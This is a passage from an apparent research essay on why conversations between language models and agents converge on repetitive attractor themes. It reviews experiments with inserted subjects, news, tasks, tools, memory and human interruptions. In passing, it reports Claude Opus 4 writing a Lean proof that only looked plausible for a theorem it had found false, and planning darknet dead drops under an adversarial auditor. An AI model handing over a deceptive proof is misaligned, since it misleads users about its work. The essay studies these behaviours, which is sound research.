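| Penalty, plus a new subject every 300 tokens, with all but the opening sentence forgotten | 3.75 |

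The penalty removed the word-for-word loops, but only a new subject improved the text much beyond that. Adding a pause or more of the model's own writing had no effect. Removing the earlier text and adding only a paragraph break gave 2.07, so most of the benefit of a fresh start came from the new subject. This may be why removing long-term memory didn't help the GPT-4-mini groups, whose agents got no new subject in its place.

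The inserted phrases contained almost no information about the world. The program used four phrases in a fixed order at fixed intervals, so someone who knew the schedule could have predicted every one. The model already had everything it needed to invent the old woman and her cat, but it didn't start a new story until the inserted phrase made it. This suggests that an isolated model may need something to make it change the subject more than it needs new facts. The phrases are still external input, so the result fits the broad explanation that models converge because they lack outside input, but it is evidence against the narrower explanation that they converge because they have used up their information.

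It also helps explain why off-topic text failed in Kaplanski's loops, since a model can ignore a complete passage about something else but has to finish half a sentence.

The fixed order also led to copying. When a phrase came up again, the model often repeated what it had written after that phrase the last time. With a new subject every 150 or 300 tokens, 65–80% of the scored stretches were mostly copies of earlier ones. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens, so it often missed the copying and rated old text as surprising. Ono Filho therefore repeated the comparison without the copies. At 300 tokens, the gain over the penalty alone was 1.25 points instead of 1.30, so copying explained little of the gain in surprise. It does show, however, that a model can quickly absorb a repeated outside signal into its loop.

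The effect of each new subject also faded. When the program waited 900 tokens between insertions, judged surprise fell from 3.18 just after an insertion to 2.00 about 750 tokens later, most of the way back to the level of the penalty alone. In Kong and colleagues' long runs, 30 rounds contained more than 11,000 words, not counting the most common ones. If their disturbed groups wrote at a similar rate, the agents produced many times more text between disturbances than it takes for this effect to fade. The apparent disagreement between the two results may therefore be due mainly to how often the interruptions came.

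Frequent interruption, though, made the text a series of restarts that never developed into a single piece. When Ono Filho used the method to search for rules for packing items into bins, it produced three to four times as many valid and distinct rules, but the best one was no better than before. Unrelated beginnings are varied in the same way as a set of short conversations, each of which could still have got stuck if it had continued. The experiments measured surprise in one base model's monologue, and an assistant in a dialogue might respond differently to an abrupt change of subject.

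### News

If models converge because they lack outside input, relevant facts about the world are the input they most clearly need, and some simulations already supply them. Most come from research on opinion and social media. In *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), 100 agents read current news every day for 15 simulated days, wrote a post each, and revised their views in response to their posts and their neighbours. At a chosen point, the program also introduced a major event, such as a large protest in Dublin against immigration. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) describes a simulator that gives news accounts well-connected positions in a network. Each agent makes ten observations before it acts, and the researchers survey the agents every 250 steps up to step 2,500.

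These simulations come close to what is needed because their input is relevant and keeps arriving, but none of them measures whether an open-ended conversation stays varied. The attitude study tracks average attitudes, polarisation and mood, and the surveys in *The Silicon Society Cookbook* track opinions. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (2026) combines daily news with major events to model trends in public attitudes.

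Agreement is a poor proxy for the kind of convergence at issue here, because agents could share an opinion on immigration and still bring up new cases every day. They could also disagree about it while repeating the same few phrases.

Other simulations give the agents too little to say. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), 128 agents received a report of a real protest or attack and decided only whether to pass it on to their neighbours. The share of agents that had passed it on could only rise over the 15 rounds, so the outcome doesn't show what they would have discussed.

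*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives its 15,000 agents much more outside text. At each of 20 steps, every agent saw a new feed of 40 posts drawn from a pool that included 32,039 posts from 35 news accounts. The study records likes, comments, reposts and follows. It leaves out the 1,165 agents that never did anything, which makes sense for a study of engagement but would hide the kind of silence in which some self-dialogues end.

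Researchers therefore lack measurements more than technology. In the attitude simulation, every agent writes a post every day, and researchers could measure the diversity of those posts directly. They would need at least two more arms for comparison, one in which the news stops after the first week and one in which the agents keep receiving the first day's news. If only fresh news kept the posts varied, new facts would matter, but if repeating the first day's news worked as well, the agents might just need something to respond to.

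Such a test would have to separate the agents' ideas from the headlines. Agents that only paraphrase a varied feed will look varied, just as inserted sentences inflated the surprise scores in an earlier version of Ono Filho's study. One solution is to have the same model summarise each headline outside a conversation, and count only the variety that the conversation adds. Shared news could also make separate conversations more alike, since they would all be about the same events, even as each one covered more topics.

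## Giving the models a topic, a task or a role

Models usually get a topic, a task or a role once, at the start of a conversation, and it mainly narrows what they may write. The instruction "Talk about climbing" rules out most other subjects but contains no facts about climbing, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. No outside text enters after the opening, so the conversation is still a closed loop. News, by contrast, arrives during the conversation and adds facts that the models could not have worked out.

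A free self-dialogue lacks both new material and an assignment, and these experiments help separate the effects of the two. If an assignment alone kept conversations from converging, a shortage of outside text could not be the main cause. An instruction in the system prompt also remains in the context at every turn. In the restoring-force equation, it is a constant term, which changes where a conversation settles but doesn't make it more varied there.

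### Claude Opus 4 with an assignment

Anthropic ran automated evaluations in which Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached the spiritual bliss state within 50 turns. The 90–100% figure for free self-dialogues counts those that turned to consciousness, an earlier stage, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reported only that most free conversations had reached the themes of the bliss state by turn 30. In a May 2025 thread, Bowman wrote that the state occurred in almost every conversation between models "after enough turns".

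The gap is still large, but the task was far from the only difference:

| | Free self-dialogues | Evaluations with a task or role |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Another instance of Claude Opus 4 | An auditor posing as a human user, usually a Claude model trained to help without refusing |
| Start | An open invitation, such as "You have complete freedom" | One of 207 instructions from researchers to the auditor |
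| Length | 30 turns in the conversations behind the word counts | Usually 32 turns, sometimes 100 |
| Other influence | None after the opening | The auditor could write the system prompt, put words in the model's mouth, rewind the conversation and invent tool results |

Everything the auditor did after its first instruction came from a model, including the invented tool results. The evaluations were closed loops too, so outside facts can't explain why fewer of them ended in bliss. The task or the partner might explain it. The auditor had a private plan, often a hostile one, and kept putting Opus 4 in situations that another instance of Opus 4 probably wouldn't have created.

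The 13% may also be too low or too high. If most of the evaluations behind it ended at the usual 32 turns, a conversation that would have reached bliss at turn 45 was cut off first. On the other hand, some of the researchers' instructions hardly set a task. In some, the auditor and the model talked freely as AI systems, and in one, the model could use only a few meaningless symbols. If ten of the 207 were like this, and Anthropic counted them, they could account for almost five of the 13 percentage points.

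According to Bowman, the researchers had fixed the number of turns in advance, and an auditor that had finished its assignment would start talking more open-endedly with the model. Many of these interactions started out adversarial, and some then moved through gratitude and awe to joyful proclamations about the perfection of all things. In one transcript, the auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking, and Opus 4 began by planning a network of darknet nodes and dead drops. Midway, it wrote that by fully understanding the system "we've fulfilled its purpose". It ended with the characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness", and a title of the Buddha.

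This order of events suggests that the task mostly postponed the state. Suppose bliss takes 30 turns of free talk to develop and the auditor finishes its work after 20. The state would then appear around turn 50, so a 100-turn evaluation would always show it and a 32-turn evaluation never would, even if the task did nothing but use up turns. Anthropic extended some evaluations to 100 turns and reported that this generally led to surprising behaviour related to spirituality and gratitude, but it gave no rate for these longer evaluations. Researchers could test whether the task had any effect after it ended by counting turns from when each auditor finished.

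Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that a request gives the model a reason to carry on. Anthropic let Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users at any time. Self-dialogues with this option ended at turn 7 on average. With simulated users, Opus 4 was least likely to leave before that turn when the user wanted help with code, legal advice or an explanation of a concept. But a simulated user can keep asking for more, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of a task given only once.

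Some themes don't persist even when a prompt asks for them. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Bowman said he had tried to reproduce another style of Claude self-dialogue he had seen online, apocalyptic prophecy styled like a computer terminal. He started conversations with instructions modelled on other people's prompts and got almost none of it, while bliss kept appearing. His prompts weren't exact copies, so other prompts may still produce the style. I think a theme introduced at the start lasts only if the model already has some tendency to continue it.

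### GPT-5.2 on climbing

In February 2026, aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan tried several such instructions on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without a topic, two instances of the model tended to end up designing systems within 30 turns. The researchers also present one conversation that they opened by telling the model to talk about climbing. It began as an ordinary chat, became stranger, and ended in a loop that the models did not leave.

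The models stopped drawing on material about climbing even though they had plenty left. Their training data includes a large part of the web, which covers thousands of routes, accidents, rivalries and pieces of equipment, and 30 messages could cover only a small fraction of them.

The researchers next wrote a system prompt that forbade the behaviour typical of GPT-5.2's attractor, an excessive focus on systems, mathematics and code. They left the topic open and again showed one conversation. It started normally, but by turn 22 the model had produced a full branching decision system.

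The prohibition stayed in the system prompt, so the model could still read it at turn 22, but it had become a much smaller share of the text. If the prohibition was 150 words long and each message 200, its share fell from 43% after the first message to about 3% by turn 22. Repeating the prohibition every few turns would show whether its shrinking share matters. We also can't tell how long it delayed the model, because the researchers don't report when decision systems first appear without it.

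They then combined the two, opening with climbing and keeping the prohibition, and got similar results in three runs. The models stayed on climbing to the end, but they discussed it in GPT-5.2's habitual way. The discussion became narrow and technical, and late in the conversation they were diagnosing cascades of failures with the same causal precision that GPT-5.2 normally applies to designing protocols.

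One reader of the post showed the climbing conversations to a friend who knows the sport, and the friend thought the models sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done any. Giving the models a topic doesn't supply that experience. Two climbers who meet every week have a new climb to talk about each time, while the models can draw only on their training and what they have just written.

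In the last variation, one of the two models played a human user. The researchers expected this to weaken the attractors by restoring something like a normal conversation. With Grok, the pair moved on to fantasy football, boss fights in the video game Elden Ring, recipes for sausages in beer, and playlists. With Claude, the main change was more creative ways of leaving, such as closing the browser tab. The researchers do not say how many runs they did with either model.

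The missing-input explanation doesn't easily account for the Grok conversation. Users ask for one thing and then another, and Grok could invent such requests without any outside text. Playing a user may have prompted it to change the subject, much as Ono Filho's inserted half-sentences did, whereas being given a topic discourages such changes. But the evidence is only a list of subjects from a short conversation, with no measure of variety, and a model playing a user might run out of new subjects by turn 100.

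Claude's exits are less surprising. People end a chat when they have what they came for, so a model that plays a user convincingly should leave at some point.

### Asking for variety

Kong and colleagues tested prompts more systematically, replacing the standard prompt of their three-agent groups with six alternatives. They did three 200-round runs of each alternative per model. They used GPT-4-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 for most of the prompts.

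One prompt changed only the setting, to a shared workspace with whiteboards and casual chatter. Another restricted the agents to history before 1900, and a third gave them a strict policy against repetition. The fourth gave each agent its own way of experiencing the world: one noticed sensations and concrete details, one looked for patterns, and one saw everything as a story. The fifth, which the researchers tried only on GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each agent a detailed persona based on a scholar's Wikipedia biography. The last prompt gave the agents structured rules for coordination.

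No prompt reliably increased the distance from the start of the conversation or between separate runs. Some helped individual models, but not consistently. Kong and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt does not prevent collapse.

I don't think the measurements support this for the history prompt, whose instructions were unusually demanding. Before writing, each agent had to list 8 to 15 topics, places and objects from earlier messages that it was not allowed to mention. It then had to think of three new subjects, pick the one furthest from the list, and write a paragraph about it. The new subject had to differ from the old ones in at least three respects, such as century, region and field.

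A group that followed these instructions would change the subject with every message, but the distance measure would barely reflect it. Kong and colleagues compare whole ten-round stretches, which hold about 70 messages if the agents write as often as in the topic-free runs. Suppose that 40% of each message's squared embedding length comes from what all the messages share, such as the format and the scholarly tone, and 60% from its own subject. Two single messages are then 0.6 apart. If the embedding of a stretch behaves like the average of its messages, the subject-specific parts largely cancel out, and two stretches are only about 0.02 apart even if they have no subjects in common.

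Separate runs would look alike for the same reason. The prompt also required every message to use the same four headings, which adds to the similarity. So we can't tell from these distances whether the agents obeyed the prompt or ignored it. We could tell from the Vendi score of single messages or from a count of topics.

The policy against repetition has the same problem, since agents were told to treat their memory as a blacklist and choose a new direction each time. The personas are a fairer test, because they did not require agents to keep changing the subject. Three agents with different temperaments stayed about as close to their starting points as three agents with the standard prompt. The biographies did no better, but the examples Kong and colleagues name are Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo, who all wrote about reasoning, decisions or evidence. A group with less in common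 might have moved further from its starting points.

The history prompt would not have produced much of a conversation even if it worked, because the agents were not allowed to pursue anything another agent had raised. The best possible result was a series of unrelated paragraphs. Ono Filho's interruptions had the same drawback.

### Sums and paraphrases

The clearest case of a small task changing the outcome comes from Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who gave DeepSeek V4 Flash arithmetic as a control to see how it behaved after a more procedural dialogue. None of the three arithmetic conversations reached bliss, compared with all five that began with a greeting. If the opening made no difference, a split this complete would have a 1 in 56 chance of occurring.

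A single message had more influence over the whole conversation than a system prompt that invited the models to explore any topic. Conversations that began with a greeting reached the spiritual phases within their first 30 messages, so if arithmetic only delayed the drift, it delayed it by at least 30 more.

A conversation can avoid bliss and still become repetitive. Lopez-Sola and colleagues describe the arithmetic conversations as a "maths drill", but they classified them by how close they came to bliss, not by how repetitive they were. If two models multiply 17 by 23, then 18 by 24, and so on for an hour, they don't approach bliss, but the form of their conversation has converged completely.

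Research on constrained tasks began earlier, with the 2024 telephone-game study by Perez and colleagues. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Because these tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, the researchers ran a follow-up with Llama-3-8B. They always asked the model for a new text inspired by the last one and varied only how large a change it could make, in five steps from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors were again stronger when the model had more freedom.

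A weaker attractor in this study may just be a slower one, because the researchers measured strength over a fixed number of steps. Suppose each minor edit closes 1% of the remaining distance to the attractor, while each radical edit closes 10%. After 50 steps, the chain of minor edits has covered 39% of the distance and the chain of radical edits more than 99%. The chain of minor edits would count as having a much weaker attractor, even though it would reach the same place after a few hundred more steps.

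Later work suggests that a tight instruction may prevent the drift rather than just slow it. In Tacheny's rewriting loop, the similarity to the original sentence levelled off, though this result comes from only one sentence and one model. A tight instruction may also make the wording repetitive, as in the two-step cycles in Wang and colleagues' paraphrases.

These results distinguish variety between conversations from variety within each one. A strict task can keep conversations different from one another because each stays on its starting subject. But it does this by excluding new ideas, so each conversation can still become repetitive. Loosening the task allows new ideas, but it also lets the model's preferences shape the conversations, which then grow more alike.

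### Tasks with a right answer

Models told to talk about climbing can follow the instruction with any remark about climbing, even one they have already made 20 times. But an attempt at a task with a checkable answer can fail. If two models are writing a program and a test fails, submitting the same program again is pointless, and the error may help them decide what to try next.

The result of a check is also information, unless it can be predicted with certainty. A test that the program has an even chance of passing provides one bit. If the chance of passing is 95%, the test provides about 0.29 bits on average, and rerunning a test that the program has already passed provides none. Checkable feedback therefore keeps supplying input until the problem is solved.

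Feedback counts as external input only if it comes from outside the models, as an error message from running code does. A partner model's opinion of the code does not count. In Anthropic's evaluations, the auditor made up the tools' output, so even what looked like outside feedback came from one of the models. Arithmetic is an intermediate case. Two models can work out that 17 times 23 is 391 without outside input, but if both make the same mistake, nothing corrects them.

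Even a precise task with a right answer can lead to a loop if the model knows that a check exists but gets no feedback from it. Anthropic published a training transcript in which Claude Opus 4 had to prove an inequality in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. The model found that the inequality fails when all three numbers are −1. It then went back and forth several times between the conclusion that the theorem was false and the user's request for a proof, while noting that Lean could not prove a false theorem. It finally wrote a proof that only looked plausible. No verdict from Lean appears in its reasoning, although one would have ended the loop. The transcript shows one model's private reasoning, not a conversation.

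A task that dictates each step, such as a drill or an exact paraphrase, seems to keep models from drifting toward their usual themes. No experiment has shown that such a task also keeps the conversation varied. If the models can finish the task and the script keeps asking for messages, the task is more likely to delay the drift than prevent it, because once they finish, they are in the same position as a pair that never had a task. A topic gives the models nothing to finish and leaves open how they discuss it. GPT-5.2 could discuss climbing as instructed and still fall into its old habits, so the topic mainly changed what its conversation converged on.

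Giving the models an unsolved problem and real feedback on their attempts has the best chance of preventing convergence altogether, because it supplies both a purpose and new information. Researchers have yet to compare this with giving the models only a topic. They could have pairs of models write the same program, then continue each conversation for 100 turns after the program is finished. Some pairs would get real test results after each attempt, some would get no results, and some would get results from another pair's program. If the conversations stay varied only until the last test passes, the task only delayed convergence. If another pair's results work as well as real ones, the interruption mattered more than the information.

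## Giving agents tools and memory but no task

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as opening a file or searching the web. In the experiments with news and inserted passages, a script controlled what outside text the model received and when, but an agent with tools can fetch its own. If models' output becomes less varied because nothing new reaches them, an agent with a good enough tool should be able to keep its output varied without a task.

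A tool opens the loop only if the text it returns comes from outside the model. A search engine returns pages that the model did not write. A folder of hospital staffing records also supplies outside text, but only until the agent has read it all. A notebook, which designers usually call long-term memory, returns the model's own earlier words, so an agent with only a notebook is still in a closed loop. Running code is a borderline case. The model did not write the output and may not have predicted it, as when a program crashes. But unless the program reads outside data, the output is only a consequence of the model's own code.

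### A notebook and an operator

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model reasoned, called a tool, and read the result, repeating these steps until it wrote a final response. It received that response as a private note to itself at the start of the next cycle, and it also kept its full history.

The central instruction was "You have no external task and can do what you want." The rest of the prompt explained that the agent existed in cycles, that its memories persisted, and that nothing outside would prompt it to act. The agent could write, read, list, search and delete entries in a memory store. It could also send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and usually wrote only when asked. It could not search the web or run code, so the operator's replies were almost the only outside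 text.

Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. In four, it ran experiments on itself. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature. The patterns depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Messages to the operator per run | Runs building projects | Runs testing itself | Runs philosophising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
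| o3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The models that wrote most about themselves also received the most outside text. This suggests that outside text did not draw these agents away from the subject. It doesn't show that the replies caused the self-examination, since an agent writing about what it is has more reason to send someone questions.

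In the transcripts of two agents, the operator's replies changed what the agent wrote next but not its subject. A Gemini agent asked the operator what its purpose was and built the answer into a description of itself. It then predicted that it would begin the ninth cycle by messaging the operator. When it began by rereading its self-description instead, it treated the failed prediction as a discovery about its nature. An Opus agent linked its own identity to Gödel's theorems until the operator challenged the connection. The agent accepted the criticism and turned to scientific theories, but the first one it chose was a theory of consciousness, which it applied to itself. When the operator later mentioned being mortal, the agent began writing about how being finite creates meaning.

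One o3 agent did the opposite with very little help. It began with ant colonies, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics, and wrote a simulation. It could not run the program, so it traced the steps in its reasoning and found four bugs. The work stayed on one subject, but each cycle added to the last, which shows that a nearly closed loop can develop an idea for at least ten cycles.

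These runs are too short to show whether the agents would eventually have narrowed. The software compared each agent's reflections across cycles and warned it when their similarity passed 70%. This rarely happened, so the agents were not yet repeating themselves closely. Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which make repeated runs more alike, so the consistency within models is less impressive than it would be at higher temperatures. Grok still produced all three patterns at temperature 0.

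In the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) added 80 newer runs with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. These agents did have a task, but it was impossible because a checker rejected every submission and stated a new requirement each time. With each tool call, the agent rated how unpleasant its situation was, from 1 to 7. The ratings rose as the failures accumulated. They fell by an average of 1.17 points after the agent used a tool that supposedly cleared its "internal buffers" but did nothing. A neutral status tool had little effect. Szeider did not measure variety in these runs, but they show that a tool result can change what a model writes without giving it any information about its task.

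### A computer of its own

Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave an agent a clean computer and told it only to decide for itself what to do. When the agent finished something, the program restarted it, and the agent looked at what it had left on the machine before choosing its next goal. Each model went through 42 of these rounds.

Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list app. Ou restarted the experiment several times on fresh machines, and each model chose its original project every time, even when Claude switched programming languages. By the end, both projects were unmaintainable. Claude had put tens of thousands of lines into one file, and Codex had created a tangle of dependencies.

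Each round began with the previous round's code still on the machine, which can explain why an agent stayed with its project but not why it chose the same project on an empty machine. Both models had the same kind of computer, so the difference between the to-do list and the Game of Life suggests habits that the models already had.

Ou then gave Claude a guideline to spend about 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Without this guideline, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulator, such as another display mode or a statistics panel. With it, Claude stayed with its favourite subject but moved on to more advanced kinds of cellular automata, including some in continuous space. The guideline contained no facts about automata, so it seems to have helped Claude use what it already knew.

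This comparison is based on one run with the guideline, one without, and Ou's own interpretation of the results. Ou did not control the temperature or try other kinds of environment, and notes that giving an agent a computer with a terminal already encourages it to program.

An earlier experiment in the same essay poses a bigger problem for the missing-input explanation. Ou ran a team of four agents for a week, in which one set goals, one wrote code, one tested it and one documented the work. The tester checked the program in every round, but the changes still shrank from useful features to log formats and variable names. Ou then removed the documenter and the tester. Over some 500 rounds, the code grew to 60,000–70,000 lines, and an attempt to reorganise it temporarily broke the program. The tester had probably helped to keep the program working, but Ou doesn't say whether the changes became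 trivial sooner or later without it. In any case, testing gives feedback only on the existing program, so it can reveal a bug in a to-do list but doesn't provide ideas for building something else.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, found a similar tendency toward familiar exercises. Their agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could run code and read, write and list files. When they let it set its own tasks, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers, all stock exercises from programming tutorials. It looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged curiosity, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

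If the agent forgot to record a finished task in its notebook, it often proposed the same one in its next run. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to record each task with the actions it took and the outcome. The distinction between open and closed loops misses this effect, because a notebook adds no outside information but can still help an agent avoid repeating itself. Kong and colleagues' more selective memory gave no reliable benefit, perhaps because it returned old messages rather than a list of finished work.

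The agent also lost outside information it had received. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its choice in the next run but did not save the request, so the effect soon disappeared. Nachkov and colleagues report these as observations of one small model, without counts, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### Having information and using it

The missing-input explanation concerns outside text that enters an agent's context, so an agent that has web access but never searches doesn't test it. An agent that searches only for its favourite subject tests it poorly. Outside text can also enter the context without affecting what the agent does.

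The restoring-force equation shows why it matters who chooses the input. News arrives regardless of what the models are discussing, but search results depend on the query, which depends on the conversation. In the earlier example, about 11% of a displacement remained after ten turns. If the agent searches for more on its current subject, and each turn the results push the conversation farther from its usual theme by a tenth of the distance, about 35% remains. If it searches for its usual theme instead, and the results pull the conversation back by a tenth, only about 3% remains. The searches change how fast the conversation returns, but neither kind pushes it in a new direction.

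Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) compared agents with and without useful material in *Read and Ignore*. They built four folders of realistic records on a city's participatory budget, hospital staffing, a college's courses and waterway monitoring. Ten models, mostly small or older, explored the folders for up to 50 turns under open instructions such as "Do what you want." The same models had also run under the same instructions in a nearly empty environment.

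The agents opened the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs, but they produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%, compared with 16.0% in the empty environment. That difference could easily be chance. They did spend more turns rereading, 17.7 per run instead of 13.9. Across all the runs with records, including some with an explicit task, the agents spent 27.3% of turns rereading and 7.9% opening a record for the first time. That is about eleven rereadings and three new records per run. Each folder held nine to eleven files beyond the introductory ones, so the agents seem to have left much of the new material unread.

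The effect varied widely between models, which the average does not show. With records, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of producing something rose from 10.7% to 32.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. Information can therefore make a difference, but its effect depends on the model.

Many agents may also have been waiting for a request. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs with records, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which it had no way to ask for, compared with 1.2% in the empty environment. When Kozachek and Srivastava told the agents to summarise the files, 86.0% of runs produced something, although the agents opened the records in only half of them. Giving the agents a task did much more to get them to act than giving them records.

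This experiment measures the agents' activity but not the variety of their output, so a Llama agent that created the same placeholder file three times counts as having produced something. The folders changed only when the agent changed them, so they could not supply new material for long. The results distinguish having access to tools and memory from using them, but they don't show whether a changing environment would prevent convergence.

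Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much agents discover when told to explore. They placed models in a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, gave them up to 100 steps, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions the models found. Three small open models averaged 22–31%, GPT-4.1 found 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%. The small models often stopped early or got stuck in loops. Training aimed only at completing tasks lowered coverage further, from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B.

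They then tested whether the discoveries were useful by having one small model attempt tasks in the same environments, with or without notes from each explorer. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the small explorers lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Every explorer had access to the same environments, so the difference came from what each one found and how well it summarised its findings. A small model's failure to explore is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger agent would do. But Ye and colleagues asked the models to explore, so their results don't show what a model would look for if left alone.

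Of the five agent studies here, only these two can separate having access to outside information from using it, because one has a comparison without records and the other measures what each explorer found. The studies by Szeider, Ou, and Nachkov and colleagues had no matching runs without the outside source. None of the five shows whether information that an agent chooses works as well as information that someone else supplies. To test this, researchers could let one agent choose its own searches and give the results, in the same order, to a second agent working on something else. Both would receive the same outside text, but only the first would have chosen it to suit its theme.

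### Searching the research literature

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to a search engine, which offers far more material than a folder. These agents did have a task, which was to develop research ideas. Groups, usually of three, discussed one of 20 topics for several rounds and then wrote a proposal. The prompts told them to search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and to cite only papers they had verified. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions per topic for each type of group.

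The study did not compare groups with and without search, so it can't show how much the searches contributed. It does show how much variety can differ between types of group when all of them can search. The main measure, the effective number of different ideas among all the proposals from one type of group, ranged from 4.65 for teams of experts from different fields to 8.08 for groups of junior researchers. Both figures are below the number of topics, partly because machine learning proposals in the same format have similar embeddings, so the difference between the figures is more informative than their size.

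The titles show the same contrast. On neuroscience, the expert teams kept recombining multi-scale modelling, changes in the connections between neurons, and clinical applications. The junior groups proposed work on memory replay, attention, the timing of neural activity, and alternatives to the usual way of training neural networks. Expertise alone doesn't explain the gap, because when the agents discussed topics as equals, those playing senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than those playing juniors.

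The search instructions may have limited what searching could add. The prompts required agents to base their searches on specific ideas from the discussion and to cite only papers that had come up in it. These rules discourage invented references, but they also make the database a source of support for the current idea. In one group, the leader opened by assigning neuroimaging to one agent and its limitations to another. The group could search a huge literature, but its final proposal stayed close to the leader's starting point. It combined neuroimaging with clinical treatment and decision-making, all of which had come up early in the discussion.

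Changing the models had a clearer effect. In groups of junior researchers, Chen and colleagues replaced three instances of DeepSeek-V3 with one each of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The effective number of ideas per topic rose from 2.76 to 3.40. There were gains on 19 of the 20 topics, although a smaller trial on five topics had found no gain. This is better evidence for the value of a different partner than the earlier experiments with mixed groups. But it concerns the variety of proposals from separate discussions, so it doesn't show that any one discussion stayed varied for longer.

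Within a discussion, ideas grew more varied from round to round, even as the group's overall direction settled. Separate discussions still converged on similar ideas. In groups of three, the 50 proposals on a topic contained an average of only about three effectively different ideas, even though every group could have looked up different papers.

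## Human turns and deployed agents

A search engine gives an agent only the text it asks for. A person can also interrupt, object, change the subject or point out that a conversation is going in circles. If models converge because nothing new reaches them, a person's messages should break their loops, and deployed agents should drift mainly when they run without human messages.

### Interrupting two Claudes

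Henry Zhang wrote a short program that connects two Claude instances and lets him take over either one's turn. In one of the runs he describes in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a Claude Sonnet 4 instance stopped claiming to be Claude after two exchanges, took the part of the human user, and asked for advice on working from home. Zhang stepped in and suggested that they were "wasting GPU cycles" in a needless loop. The instance apologised, called the remark "inappropriate and inaccurate", and stayed in its role.

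Like Claude Sonnet's warning to Grok, the remark criticised the loop but didn't suggest another topic. Zhang's program also puts his words where the partner's message would go, so the instance may have had no sign that a person had written them.

A new request would have been a stronger test. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that someone was watching and offered to help with anything if that person sent a normal message. Zhang does not describe sending one, and the pairs kept saying goodbye. Before that, they had found subjects on their own, including whether a hot dog is a sandwich, which they debated for more than 20 exchanges.

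In some runs, the models also had four tools for leaving the conversation. One came with an instruction never to use it, and the others carried an invented penalty, such as a $10,000 bill. Conversations started looping sooner when the models had these tools, even though they almost never used them. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, left early when it could do so freely. A forbidden exit may only give the models another reason to discuss leaving. But in some of these runs Zhang also changed the system prompt, telling the models that useless conversations were bad for business and that they had to end them. That change alone could have made the loops start sooner.

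Zhang did all this in a weekend. He doesn't report how many runs he did or give turn counts to support "sooner", and he chose which conversations to describe. The rejected remark shows that a human turn can fail to break a loop, but not how often this happens.

### Which messages keep a model in character

A larger study, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), tracked how a model's internal state moves during a conversation. The researchers had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, and also as the default assistant. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes, and averaged them for each role. The axis runs from the average of the roles to the average of the default assistant. A response's position on it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

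When the researchers pushed the activations far from the assistant end, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B wrote in a mystical, poetic style. This suggests that a model could turn to spiritual talk because it has lost its usual character, even if it isn't short of material, although nobody has shown that Claude's self-dialogues work this way.

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end, while demands that they reflect on their own workings or describe their experience moved them away from it.

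The users in these conversations were GPT-5, Kimi K2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing a person, so every conversation, including the stable ones, was a closed loop after its opening instructions. A lack of outside text therefore can't explain why conversations drifted in philosophy but not in coding. The kind of message seems to matter more than whether it brings in outside facts.

The embedding of the latest user message also accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

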